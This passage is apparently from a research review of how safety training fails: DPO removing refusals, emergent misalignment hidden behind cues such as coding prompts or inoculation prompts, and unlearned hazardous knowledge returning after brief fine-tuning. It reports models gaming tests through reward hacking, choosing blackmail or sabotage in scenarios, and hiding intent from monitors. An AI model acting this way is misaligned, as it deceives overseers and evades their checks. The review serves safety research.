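Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined two defences meant to protect a model from later harmful fine-tuning, and varied the strength of each. At four strengths of one defence, the model refused 30%, 40%, 30% and 30% of harmful requests after the fine-tuning. They did not test an undefended model, so the results don't show whether any of these strengths was better or worse than no defence. They also used only ten requests, and two runs at the same setting gave 20% and 40%, so the higher rate at the second strength may be due to chance.

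Li and Zhao propose moving the protection outside the model, into a separate program. They argue that refusal suits harmful text, where the harm lies in the words, but not harmful actions. Whether an agent should delete a file depends on what its user has allowed, and the model may have no record of that. The separate program would check each action against the user's permissions and the source of the instruction, then allow the action, narrow it or ask a person. This follows the old security principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access it needs.

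Some support for this doesn't depend on the chosen attacks. In another study that Li and Zhao cite, leading models with no defence training stayed within the access a task needed on fewer than 15% of requests. But Li and Zhao did not build or test the monitor, and they list hard problems it would face: specifying permissions for open-ended tasks, avoiding blocking legitimate work, tracking where each instruction came from, and deciding what an agent may pass on to its helpers. They also see the harm from defence training as a reason to remove it once the monitor is in place, but their evidence is too weak to justify that.

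### When both refusals become less likely

Preference training can fail even when a model has no misleading cues to learn. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of this training. For each prompt there is a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

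loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺) / p(y⁻) ) − log( p₀(y⁺) / p₀(y⁻) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the current model gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model (usually the model before this training), and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Developers choose the constant β, often 0.1, and in theory a higher value keeps the model closer to the reference. The loss falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both probabilities drop, as long as the rejected answer's drops by a larger proportion. Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability.

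Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with a polite refusal 50% of the time, a blunt refusal 40% and a harmful answer 10%. A developer trains it to prefer the polite refusal to the blunt one. Afterwards, it gives the polite refusal 30% of the time, the blunt one 3% and the harmful answer 67%. The polite refusal was 1.25 times as likely as the blunt one and is now ten times as likely. With β at 0.1, the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.595, so training appears to be working even though the model gives the harmful answer far more often.

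The way a language model represents words helps explain why the lost probability can go to an answer with the opposite meaning. The model keeps a list of numbers for each word, and its current internal state is another such list. To score a possible next word, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. As an invented example, let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1), where the first number roughly tracks how negative a word is. Training that favours "No" over "Never" pushes the internal state in the direction of the difference between them, (−1, 1). Adding (−1, 1) to the state changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as the developer wanted, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

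Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for one-word answers, in a simplified model where training can change the internal states directly. Training also changes the word lists, which favours the preferred word. If training changed only those lists, the preferred word's probability would never fall.

They saw the effect in practice when they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on single prompts. Each prompt asked whether the model would endorse a statement that the ends justify the means, and the training favoured "No" over "Never". After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 40 percentage points. By step 25, other spellings of "no" had together gained about 99 points, so the probability of "Yes" was close to zero.

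With IPO, a related loss, "Yes" had gained 5 points after five steps and 50 points after 25, but by step 100 another spelling of "no" had gained 94 points. This looks like an example of claim B, because brief training produced the wrong answer and longer training removed it. But it is a toy case with one prompt and one-word answers. Two larger models trained with DPO showed such a rise in only a few runs.

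### Refusal training that removed refusals

The main experiment was closer to real safety training. Razin and colleagues started from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. They took 435 unsafe prompts, set aside 15% for testing, and had each model generate two answers to each prompt. An automated judge classified each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were ranked above non-refusals. When both answers were of the same type, another model picked the better one. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

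After one pass of DPO through the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate on them fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on the test prompts were similar. The researchers trained the models only to refuse, not to stay helpful, so the usual trade-off between safety and usefulness can't explain the result.

This is a much clearer example of claim A than the prompt-injection study. Razin and colleagues compared each model with itself before training, and they did not select prompts because they showed a drop. However, they used the highest learning rate (the size of each training step) that kept training stable, so a lower rate might do less damage. They also don't report refusal rates partway through training, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the harm had peaked or whether more training would have reversed it.

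Their remedy is to leave out pairs whose answers the model represents too similarly. They measure this with a centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

S⁺ is the sum of the model's internal states as it processes the preferred answer, S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer, and the dot means multiplying the two sums entry by entry and adding the results. In tests on general preference data, training on the highest-scoring pairs lowered the preferred answers' probability the most, while training on low-scoring pairs raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the falls.

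In the refusal experiment, the researchers adjusted the score for answer length and kept only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs, about 18 per model. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Training on pairs with clearly different answers, one labelled by humans as a refusal and the other as a non-refusal, also avoided the problem.

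Filtering worked with up to 15% of the pairs, but beyond that refusals fell, as they had with the full set. If the dose is the share of pairs used, this is the reverse of claim B, because a small dose helped and a large one did harm. But the researchers added the most distinct pairs first, so larger sets included worse pairs. A developer who trained on a random 15% would have no reason to expect the same benefit.

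### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is always harmful, and later work supports their caution. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, gave eight models general instruction training and then DPO on a public safety dataset. DPO made the models much less likely to answer harmful requests, even though the preferred answers lost probability in the one model where they tracked this. Some of that probability had probably gone to other refusals. However, the models also refused too many harmless requests and gave poorer answers.

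Their own method, Suan, adds a penalty when either answer's probability moves away from its starting value. It kept most of DPO's safety gain with fewer needless refusals. They also tried several values of β on Llama-3.1. At 0.01, the quality of the DPO-trained model's answers collapsed, and the attack success rate no longer measured safety, since a model that writes nonsense can't give much harmful help. Changing β also did not reliably control how far DPO moved the model from its starting point, so β is a poor scale for the dose unless testers also measure how much the model has changed.

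The length of training matters as well. *ACPO* (2026) tracks DPO on models that handle both images and text, using a reward that measures how much more likely an answer has become. The preferred answer's reward rose at first, then fell markedly after about step 1,000, ending near +2. Stopping earlier would have been better in this case, but on the usual definition of this reward, a positive value means that the preferred answer was still more likely than before training.

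Researchers have since tried to reduce displacement by changing the loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces displacement to DPO's failure to account for answers outside the training pairs, and adds a term to correct this. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) derives a condition that a loss must meet to limit displacement. A new loss that meets the condition reduced displacement in tests, but meeting it has not been proven to be enough.

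Filtering out pairs of similar answers also has a drawback, because those pairs can teach a model fine distinctions. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and changing how the model trains on them. On general preference data, its method, MixDPO, outperformed two earlier changes to the loss function that were meant to prevent displacement. That comparison measured general answer quality, so it doesn't show whether MixDPO would have prevented the loss of refusals in Razin and colleagues' models.

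## Diluting or correcting harmful training data

Fine-tuning data sometimes contains examples that teach bad behaviour, such as code with security holes or dangerous medical advice. A developer who can't find and remove them all can mix in good examples, train on good examples afterwards, or add an instruction to the bad ones marking them as exceptions. The baseline for each remedy is a model trained on the same bad examples without the remedy. Most of these remedies made models behave better on average, but they often left bad behaviour that appeared only when a prompt resembled the training data. In one experiment, a remedy produced behaviour that the baseline model never showed under the same prompt.

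### How a narrow fault spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

OpenAI's explanation, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious character because such a character would be likely to give those answers, and the model also takes on the rest of that character's behaviour. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that prompts closer to the training data in the original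 model's internal representation drew out more misalignment, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Whichever account is right, a test can miss much of a model's misalignment if its questions are very different from the training data. Even with no remedy applied, GPT-4o's misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when Betley and colleagues reworded the prompts to suggest coding.

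### Mixing in good examples

When OpenAI mixed good and bad answers in training data, the standard test detected misalignment only when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was wrong. A developer might conclude that a dataset with 20% insecure code is safe.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the misalignment was really gone. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three times on each mix. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each. In half of the tests, they added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, telling the model to write its answer as text inside a Python program. The questions still had nothing to do with code.

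| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, coding-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Mixing 10% good data with 90% insecure code was enough for GPT-4o to pass the ordinary test. Raising the share of good data to 80% lowered its rate of misaligned answers under the coding-style prompt by less than three percentage points. With 95% good data, models still gave some misaligned answers when they had to write in that format.

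On average, misalignment under the coding-style prompt rose steadily with the share of insecure code. More good data helped, if only slightly, which is the opposite of claim A. Some individual questions behaved differently. When Dubiński and colleagues offered GPT-4o one wish, for example, misaligned answers became less common at some higher shares of insecure code. To check that this wasn't noise, they trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%, and found that the 95% confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. So on some questions, adding more good data was worse than adding less. But the extra runs did not include a model trained only on insecure code, so they don't establish that adding good data was ever worse than adding none.

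The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that were poisonous if they contained fish and safe otherwise. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1's misalignment was easier to detect, because it gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

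These experiments don't show how the treated models compare with untreated ones when both see the cue. Mai and Kaczér (2026) made that comparison in *ContextLift*, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice, with or without 1,080 good examples on general topics. The cue was a single sentence in which the user describes a situation from the same field as the bad advice.

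| Bad advice | Cue in the prompt | No good examples | General good examples | Half with a borrowed context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | No | 36.0% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Security | Yes | 63.4% | 18.9% | 2.6% |
| Legal | No | 37.7% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Legal | Yes | 69.5% | 41.9% | 6.1% |
| Medical | No | 34.4% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Medical | Yes | 75.3% | 58.2% | 12.8% |

General good examples lowered misalignment in every case, but much less when the cue was present. In the medical case, they removed 84% of the misalignment without the cue and only 23% with it. The 23% is uncertain because the rates count only coherent answers, and about 40% of the untreated model's answers to cued prompts were incoherent. If that share holds for the untreated medical model, about 45% of all its cued answers were misaligned. The treated model could then have given more misaligned answers than the untreated one,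 if few enough of its own answers were incoherent.

Mai and Kaczér explain the effect as a false association. In the training mix, a sentence about the user's medical situation always comes before bad advice, so the model learns to treat the situation as a signal to misbehave. Adding good data on other subjects doesn't correct this, because that data never pairs the situation with a good answer.

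Their remedy, ContextLift, copies opening sentences from the fine-tuning data and adds them to half of the good examples, without changing the answers. The last column of the table gives the results. The total number of examples stayed the same, and repeating good examples without the added sentences did not help. Sentences from everyday chat gave about three-quarters of the benefit, so a developer can get most of the benefit without knowing which subject is affected. The model still gave bad advice more than 90% of the time when asked for advice in the affected field. Mai and Kaczér tested only one amount of good data, and they could not properly test the method on insecure code because that data barely misaligned this model.

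Training data can cause misalignment even when it contains no bad examples to dilute. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 examples of sensible advice to share or keep research data. The models began to give the same advice about private data, such as the records of a mobile app's users. The share of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, while scores on general alignment tests barely changed.

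Bakman and colleagues then tested two remedies in several amounts. Adding between 500 and 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce misalignment, which rose and fell as the number grew. Adding good answers to privacy questions lowered it steadily, and 50 of them brought it back to about the original level. A developer who saw the general examples fail might reasonably add more of them. Adding the 50 privacy examples instead would require knowing that privacy was the problem.

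### Training on good examples afterwards

A developer who discovers emergent misalignment after fine-tuning can continue training on good data. OpenAI's researchers found that this works quickly. In a GPT-4o model misaligned by training on insecure code, 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples in each, cut misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice cut them to 0.5%. However, the model corrected with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. The researchers suggest that good data from another field mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading and does less to undo the original training.

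Dubiński and colleagues used much larger doses, fine-tuning misaligned GPT-4o models on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, with three runs at each dose. Misalignment fell as the dose rose, both with and without the coding-style prompt. After 10,000 conversations, 0.41% of the models' answers were misaligned with the coding-style prompt, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model, followed the same pattern, though DeepSeek still showed some misalignment after about 43,000 conversations.

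A rate of 0.41% is about one answer in 240, far below the 20% or more that remained after mixing. On these figures, later training is a much better remedy than mixing, though the two experiments used different amounts of data. The gap between cued and uncued answers might matter more in a system that handles millions of coding requests.

More misalignment survived in a realistic training run at Anthropic. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues there studied models that had learned reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating, for example by tampering with the tests that check their code. The models became misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave them standard safety training, which consisted of chat conversations. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents. The safety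 training had not made the models' behavior as agents worse, but researchers could no longer use chat tests to detect the misalignment that remained.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to close a similar gap in its Claude 4 models, whose safety training also consisted mostly of chat. The models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios that gave them a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When they regenerated the training answers with instructions that led the assistant to explain its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly tripling the amount of this data lowered it to about 1%.

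Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This dataset was one twenty-eighth the size of their largest one and much less like the test, but it produced as good a result. The model also did better on a broad automated assessment of alignment, whereas training on scenarios like the test had not reduced misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call training on such scenarios risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it overall.

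Anthropic had already used the narrow approach on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail in the test scenarios, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the narrow data. The controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence, and suggest that the narrow training left the wider problem mostly unchanged but made one test of it uninformative.

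Kutasov and colleagues don't expect teaching a model principles to stop it from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. They trained it to follow a short constitution that included rules against causing harm and gaming tests, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the models trained on the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the model without that training. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal.

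The constitution did change how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a weapon was small. The figure for the ordinary model was 34%. In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, automated monitors detected a smaller share of the cheating by models trained on the constitution. This may be a case of hidden harm, although those models still cheated less than the ordinary one on written tasks unlike those in training. Earlier research cited by Khursheed and colleagues found that penalising a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning can train it to hide its intent.

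### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad training examples but adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, such as a request for insecure code. The bad answer is then a way of following an unusual instruction, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt the behaviour in general. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Inoculation prompting often works. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) used it while training a Qwen2.5 model on insecure code, and misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to none. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%. Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

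The weakness is that the training instruction can become a cue for the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues showed this with a dataset containing 90 harmless-looking answers about personal details, such as a favourite composer, which together fit Adolf Hitler. The questions all asked for answers in the same unusual format. Models fine-tuned on this data sometimes say they are Hitler when a question asks for that format. The researchers trained ten GPT-4.1 models on the dataset with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. Inoculation failed in one model, which they left out of later tests. They asked the other nine their names in that format, with and without the system prompt from training.

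| Model | Says it is Hitler, no system prompt | Says it is Hitler, training prompt present |
|---|---|---|
| Not inoculated | 31% | 0% |
| Inoculated | Almost never | Nearly 100% |

Dubiński and colleagues compare the figure of nearly 100% with the 31% for models without inoculation. The gap is wider when both are given the same prompt, because models without inoculation never claimed to be Hitler in response to it. On that prompt, inoculation raised measured harm from zero to nearly the maximum, which is a clear case of claim A. The result is not evidence for or against claim B, because the researchers applied the treatment at only one strength, to every example.

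Users are unlikely to write that exact prompt. More worryingly, other prompts also brought the character back, including an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. The rates varied widely between training runs. When prompted to be funny when roleplaying, some inoculated models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so 90% of the time. But models without inoculation made the claim 69% of the time with the same prompt, so this result is weak evidence that inoculation made things worse.

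The effect on other harmful behaviour was also much smaller. On the eight standard questions, inoculation lowered misaligned answers from 11% to 6% with no system prompt. With the training prompt, inoculated models gave misaligned answers 13% of the time, within the 3–19% range of models without inoculation across various prompts. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the Hitler character completely by default, and only prompts very close to it brought the character back.

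Making inoculation stronger may not solve the problem. In a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani that Dubiński and colleagues cite, the prompts that best suppressed misalignment by default were also the strongest triggers when he used them again after training. A newer version, in which O'Brien and colleagues inoculated the model before fine-tuning, had the same weakness. Misaligned answers rose from 21% to 51% when they mentioned the special context from training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were most likely to bring the behaviour back when they put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. Similar wording was a less reliable predictor, so the dangerous prompts are hard to list in advance.

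The inoculation prompt also triggers less misalignment when the model wrote its own training answers. After GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, 11.6% of its answers under the prompt were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Including the reasoning behind the answers helped too. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the prompt was 3.1% with the reasoning, 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same data, and 18.4% with answers from a model that hadn't reasoned at all. Anthropic trains on both the model's own answers and its reasoning, which may explain why its results look better. Anthropic also ran its main tests without the training prompt, so they would not have shown how strong a cue for misalignment the prompt had become.

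Another way to weaken the cue is to inoculate only part of the data. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used datasets in which most examples taught both something useful and something unwanted. They took a clean 5% of the examples, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. The rest kept the inoculation prompt. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this reduced unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts, and the models kept more of what the developer wanted them to learn. Repeating the clean examples while still inoculating everything worked less well.

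Here a partial measure sometimes made things worse. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues gave all the clean examples the same ordinary prompt, without repeating them, unwanted behaviour fell on average. But in the model whose unwanted behaviour was writing poetically, it rose above the level under full inoculation. Varied prompts produced less of it than the single prompt did. Bad examples mistakenly included in the clean group increased the unwanted behaviour, but clean examples left among the inoculated ones did little harm.

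Drake and Eberstadt report a more serious failure with another remedy. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while pushing its activations away from the direction associated with a misaligned character. This was expected to weaken the character, but misaligned answers doubled, from about 24% to about 50%, in three training runs. Pushing in random directions did not raise the rate, so the choice of direction mattered. This is also an instance of claim A, and the misalignment appeared without a special cue. A related method, which kept training from moving the model along that direction, had reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the character is a dispensable shortcut when a model learns to write insecure code, but part of a more complex solution when it learns to give openly harmful advice. They tested only one family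 of models.

### When a hidden fault is worse than an obvious one

Dubiński and colleagues think that mixing, later training and inoculation may still help if developers know the limits of these methods. The methods often remove misalignment from ordinary conversations and usually reduce it when the cue is present. Whether they leave people better off depends partly on what the developer would have done with the untreated model.

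Suppose an untreated model misbehaves in 20% of tests, so the developer doesn't release it. A treated version passes the same tests, so the developer releases it, but it misbehaves in 5% of conversations that contain a certain cue. If 2% of conversations contain the cue, the overall rate is 0.1%, and the treated model does harm 1,000 times in a million conversations. The untreated model would have done harm 200,000 times if released, but unreleased it did none. In this example, treatment is worse only if testing would have stopped the untreated model.

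Suppose that testing prevents the untreated model's release with probability p, and that the model would misbehave as often in use as in tests. Its expected rate of harm is then 20% × (1 − p), which is below 0.1% only if p is above 99.5%. A developer who sometimes releases models despite bad results, or whose tests are unreliable, should therefore prefer the treated model.

The answer depends on how often the cue appears. In a coding assistant, a cue such as a request for code might appear in 60% of conversations. The treated model would then misbehave in 3% of conversations, and holding back the untreated model would become the safer policy once p exceeds 85%. None of the experiments measured how developers make such decisions, so nobody knows what value of p is realistic.

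A developer could also test the treated model with the cue and find the 5%. To do that, the developer would need some idea of what the bad examples had in common, and Dubiński and colleagues doubt that a tester who hasn't seen the training data would guess it. The developer who held back the untreated model at least has a reason to look for the bad examples.

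## Unlearning that leaves knowledge recoverable

A developer may find that a finished model contains knowledge it shouldn't, such as facts useful for making biological weapons. Retraining the model without the text it came from would remove that knowledge, but this is too expensive for a large model. Approximate unlearning is a cheaper alternative, a short round of extra training meant to leave the model as if it had never learned the material. Unlearned models often do badly on questions about the removed subject, but a little fine-tuning can restore nearly all the knowledge they seemed to have lost.

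### How approximate unlearning works

The developer needs two collections of text. The forget set covers the knowledge to remove, and the retain set covers knowledge to keep, often from nearby subjects. Most methods, according to Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, then train the model to minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

L = λ_F L_F + λ_R L_R

L_F falls as the model stops reproducing the forget set, and L_R stays low as long as the model performs well on the retain set. The developer chooses the weights λ_F and λ_R.

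The simplest choice of L_F is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards. It minimises

L_F = average of log p(y | x)

over the forget set, where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y after the prompt x. Pushing that probability from 0.5 down to 0.01 takes the logarithm from −0.7 to −4.6, and pushing it on to 0.0001 takes it to −9.2. Since the logarithm has no floor, the loss can always go lower, and a long run wrecks the model. Singh and colleagues used gradient ascent without a retain loss on a small Llama model. Its accuracy on the forget set fell from 76% to zero, but so did its accuracy on the retain set, from 60.1%.

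Other methods scramble the model's internal representations. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), whose forget loss is the sum of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens of the forget set, where h(t) is the model's internal state at token t, u is a fixed random direction and c sets the size of the target vector. After training, text about the forbidden subject produces something close to noise in the middle layers, and the later layers can make little use of it. The retain loss keeps the internal states for other text close to what they were.

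The dose therefore has at least three parts: the number of training steps, the learning rate, and the weight on forgetting relative to retaining. Doses are hard to compare across methods because each loss has its own units. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) uses the same number of steps for most of its 12 methods, but lists retain weights from 1 to 5,000. The same settings can also have very different effects on different models. RMU cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on questions about dangerous biology from 69.8% to 32.9%, but did not lower the score of the larger Qwen3-32B. Because developers can't tell the real dose from the settings, they usually judge it by accuracy on the forget set.

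### Why a low score is weak evidence

A model can score badly after unlearning because it has lost the knowledge, or because it still has the knowledge but no longer produces it. Rewording the questions catches some of the cases where the knowledge remains. Singh and colleagues asked about each fact in many paraphrases, with and without unrelated questions and answers before them, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model got every version wrong. Every method they tested looked worse by this standard than when they asked each question once. Part of the difference comes from giving the model more tries, since the original model's score also rose.

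A relearning test goes further by briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model and measuring how much of the missing knowledge returns. However, fine-tuning could also teach the knowledge afresh. To avoid this, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), chose facts that are hard to infer from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. If the model can again date events it wasn't retrained on, the dates must still have been in its weights. Xiao, Xu and colleagues, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), cite Deeb and Roger as finding recovery rates above 88% for the leading methods of the time.

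### How much comes back

Ataee and Triantafillou looked at what unlearning had changed inside a model before they tried to reverse it. For each weight, they measured how strongly the model's loss on a piece of text responds to a small change in that weight. They compared these sensitivities before and after unlearning on three kinds of text: the forget set, neighbouring material that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. The percentage shift puts each unlearned model into one of four classes:

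- No-op: the shift is below 1.5% on all three kinds of text.
- Partially localized: the forget set shifts more than the neighbouring material.
- Collateral dominant: the neighbouring material shifts at least as much as the forget set.
- Globally destructive: general text shifts by more than 1%, and by at least three-quarters as much as whichever of the other two shifted more.

They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on 50 documents from the forget set. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%.

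| Method | Class | Dangerous biology, after unlearning | Dangerous biology, after relearning | General knowledge, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 69.8% | Not given | 65.7% |
| ATU | No-op | 69.8% | 70.5% | 65.7% |
| RMU | Partially localized | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Adaptive-RMU | Collateral dominant | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| NPO | Collateral dominant | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
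| DPO | Collateral dominant | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% |
| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |

Before relearning, RMU looks like the best choice, with a low score on dangerous biology and almost no loss of general knowledge. After relearning, its biology score is within half a point of the original model's. The same happened on Zephyr-7B, another open model, where RMU and a similar method called RSV had both lowered scores on hazardous questions to near chance. Relearning raised the average score on the biology and cybersecurity questions by 27.8 percentage points for RMU and 26.9 for RSV, reversing nearly all of the drop from unlearning.

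Models that unlearning had barely changed regained almost no accuracy because they had lost almost none, so the amount recovered is a misleading way to rank methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, every model that unlearning had changed but not ruined recovered to near the original score, so the models that recovered most were those that had lost most. This probably explains much of the 0.65 correlation that Ataee and Triantafillou report between the internal shift on the forget set and the accuracy recovered.

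Fine-tuning ATU's untouched model on the same 50 documents raised its score by less than one point, so the documents added little to the knowledge already in the model. New biology knowledge from the documents is therefore unlikely to explain the 36-point gain in RMU's model.

Models in the globally destructive class mostly resisted relearning, but only because they could no longer answer questions about anything. The Zephyr model ruined by gradient ascent still regained 16.5 points. Ataee and Triantafillou used only one, fairly gentle strength of relearning, and expect a stronger one to recover more from every model.

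### Comparing methods at equal forget accuracy

Xiao and colleagues have an explanation for why the knowledge returns so easily. A model's internal states vary a lot along a few directions, which carry what many texts have in common, and only slightly along thousands of others, which carry details of particular texts. The researchers found that unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change there. In an idealised model of training, they derive the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction k:

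recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is how much the original model's states vary along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose cσ_k² is 0.1 for a dominant direction. After 50 steps, relearning has reversed 99% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it has reversed 5%.

Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the internal states before computing the forget loss. Training must then act on the remaining directions, which relearning is slow to restore. They tested MCU as Deeb and Roger did, by retraining the model on 80% of the forget set and measuring its accuracy on the other 20%.

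A fair comparison of two unlearning methods has to account for each model's accuracy before relearning. A model that goes from 32% to 43% regains less than one that goes from 20% to 37%, but its accuracy is higher both before and after. Xiao and colleagues therefore saved a copy of each model after every pass through the data, ran the relearning test on every copy, and compared copies with nearly the same accuracy on the forget set. Both methods scramble the parts of the model thought to store facts and use CIR, which filters shared directions out of each training update. One of them also uses MCU.

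| Questions | Method | Unlearning steps | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Without MCU | 96 | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Cybersecurity | With MCU | 208 | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology | Without MCU | 154 | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology | With MCU | 231 | 22.8% | 25.4% |

The two cybersecurity models are indistinguishable on the ordinary test but differ by more than six points after relearning, so accuracy on the forget set is a poor measure of how thoroughly a model has forgotten. MCU also needed more steps to reach the same accuracy, so comparing the methods at an equal number of steps would have given a different result. In the full cybersecurity results, which the researchers did not match for starting accuracy, an older technique called sharpness-aware minimisation did better than MCU, holding the score after relearning to 28.5%, against 31.6%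 for MCU.

In one of their sweeps, a partial dose did worse than none. The dose is K, the number of dominant directions that MCU removes, and the baseline is the same unlearning method without MCU. On the biology questions, accuracy after relearning was 29.7% without MCU, 36.7% at K = 2, and between 24.2% and 26.4% for every K tried from 4 to 32. This pattern matches claim B, in which the worst dose lies between zero and full. But the held-out fifth of the biology set is only about 29 questions, so the seven-point rise is roughly two questions, and the cybersecurity questions show no such peak. Even at K = 2, the model remained far below the 64.0% it scored before any unlearning.

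### Unlearning for longer

Singh and colleagues report the clearest effect of dose on recoverability. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions in the forget set. It measures the distance from that reply with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities P and Q with their average M:

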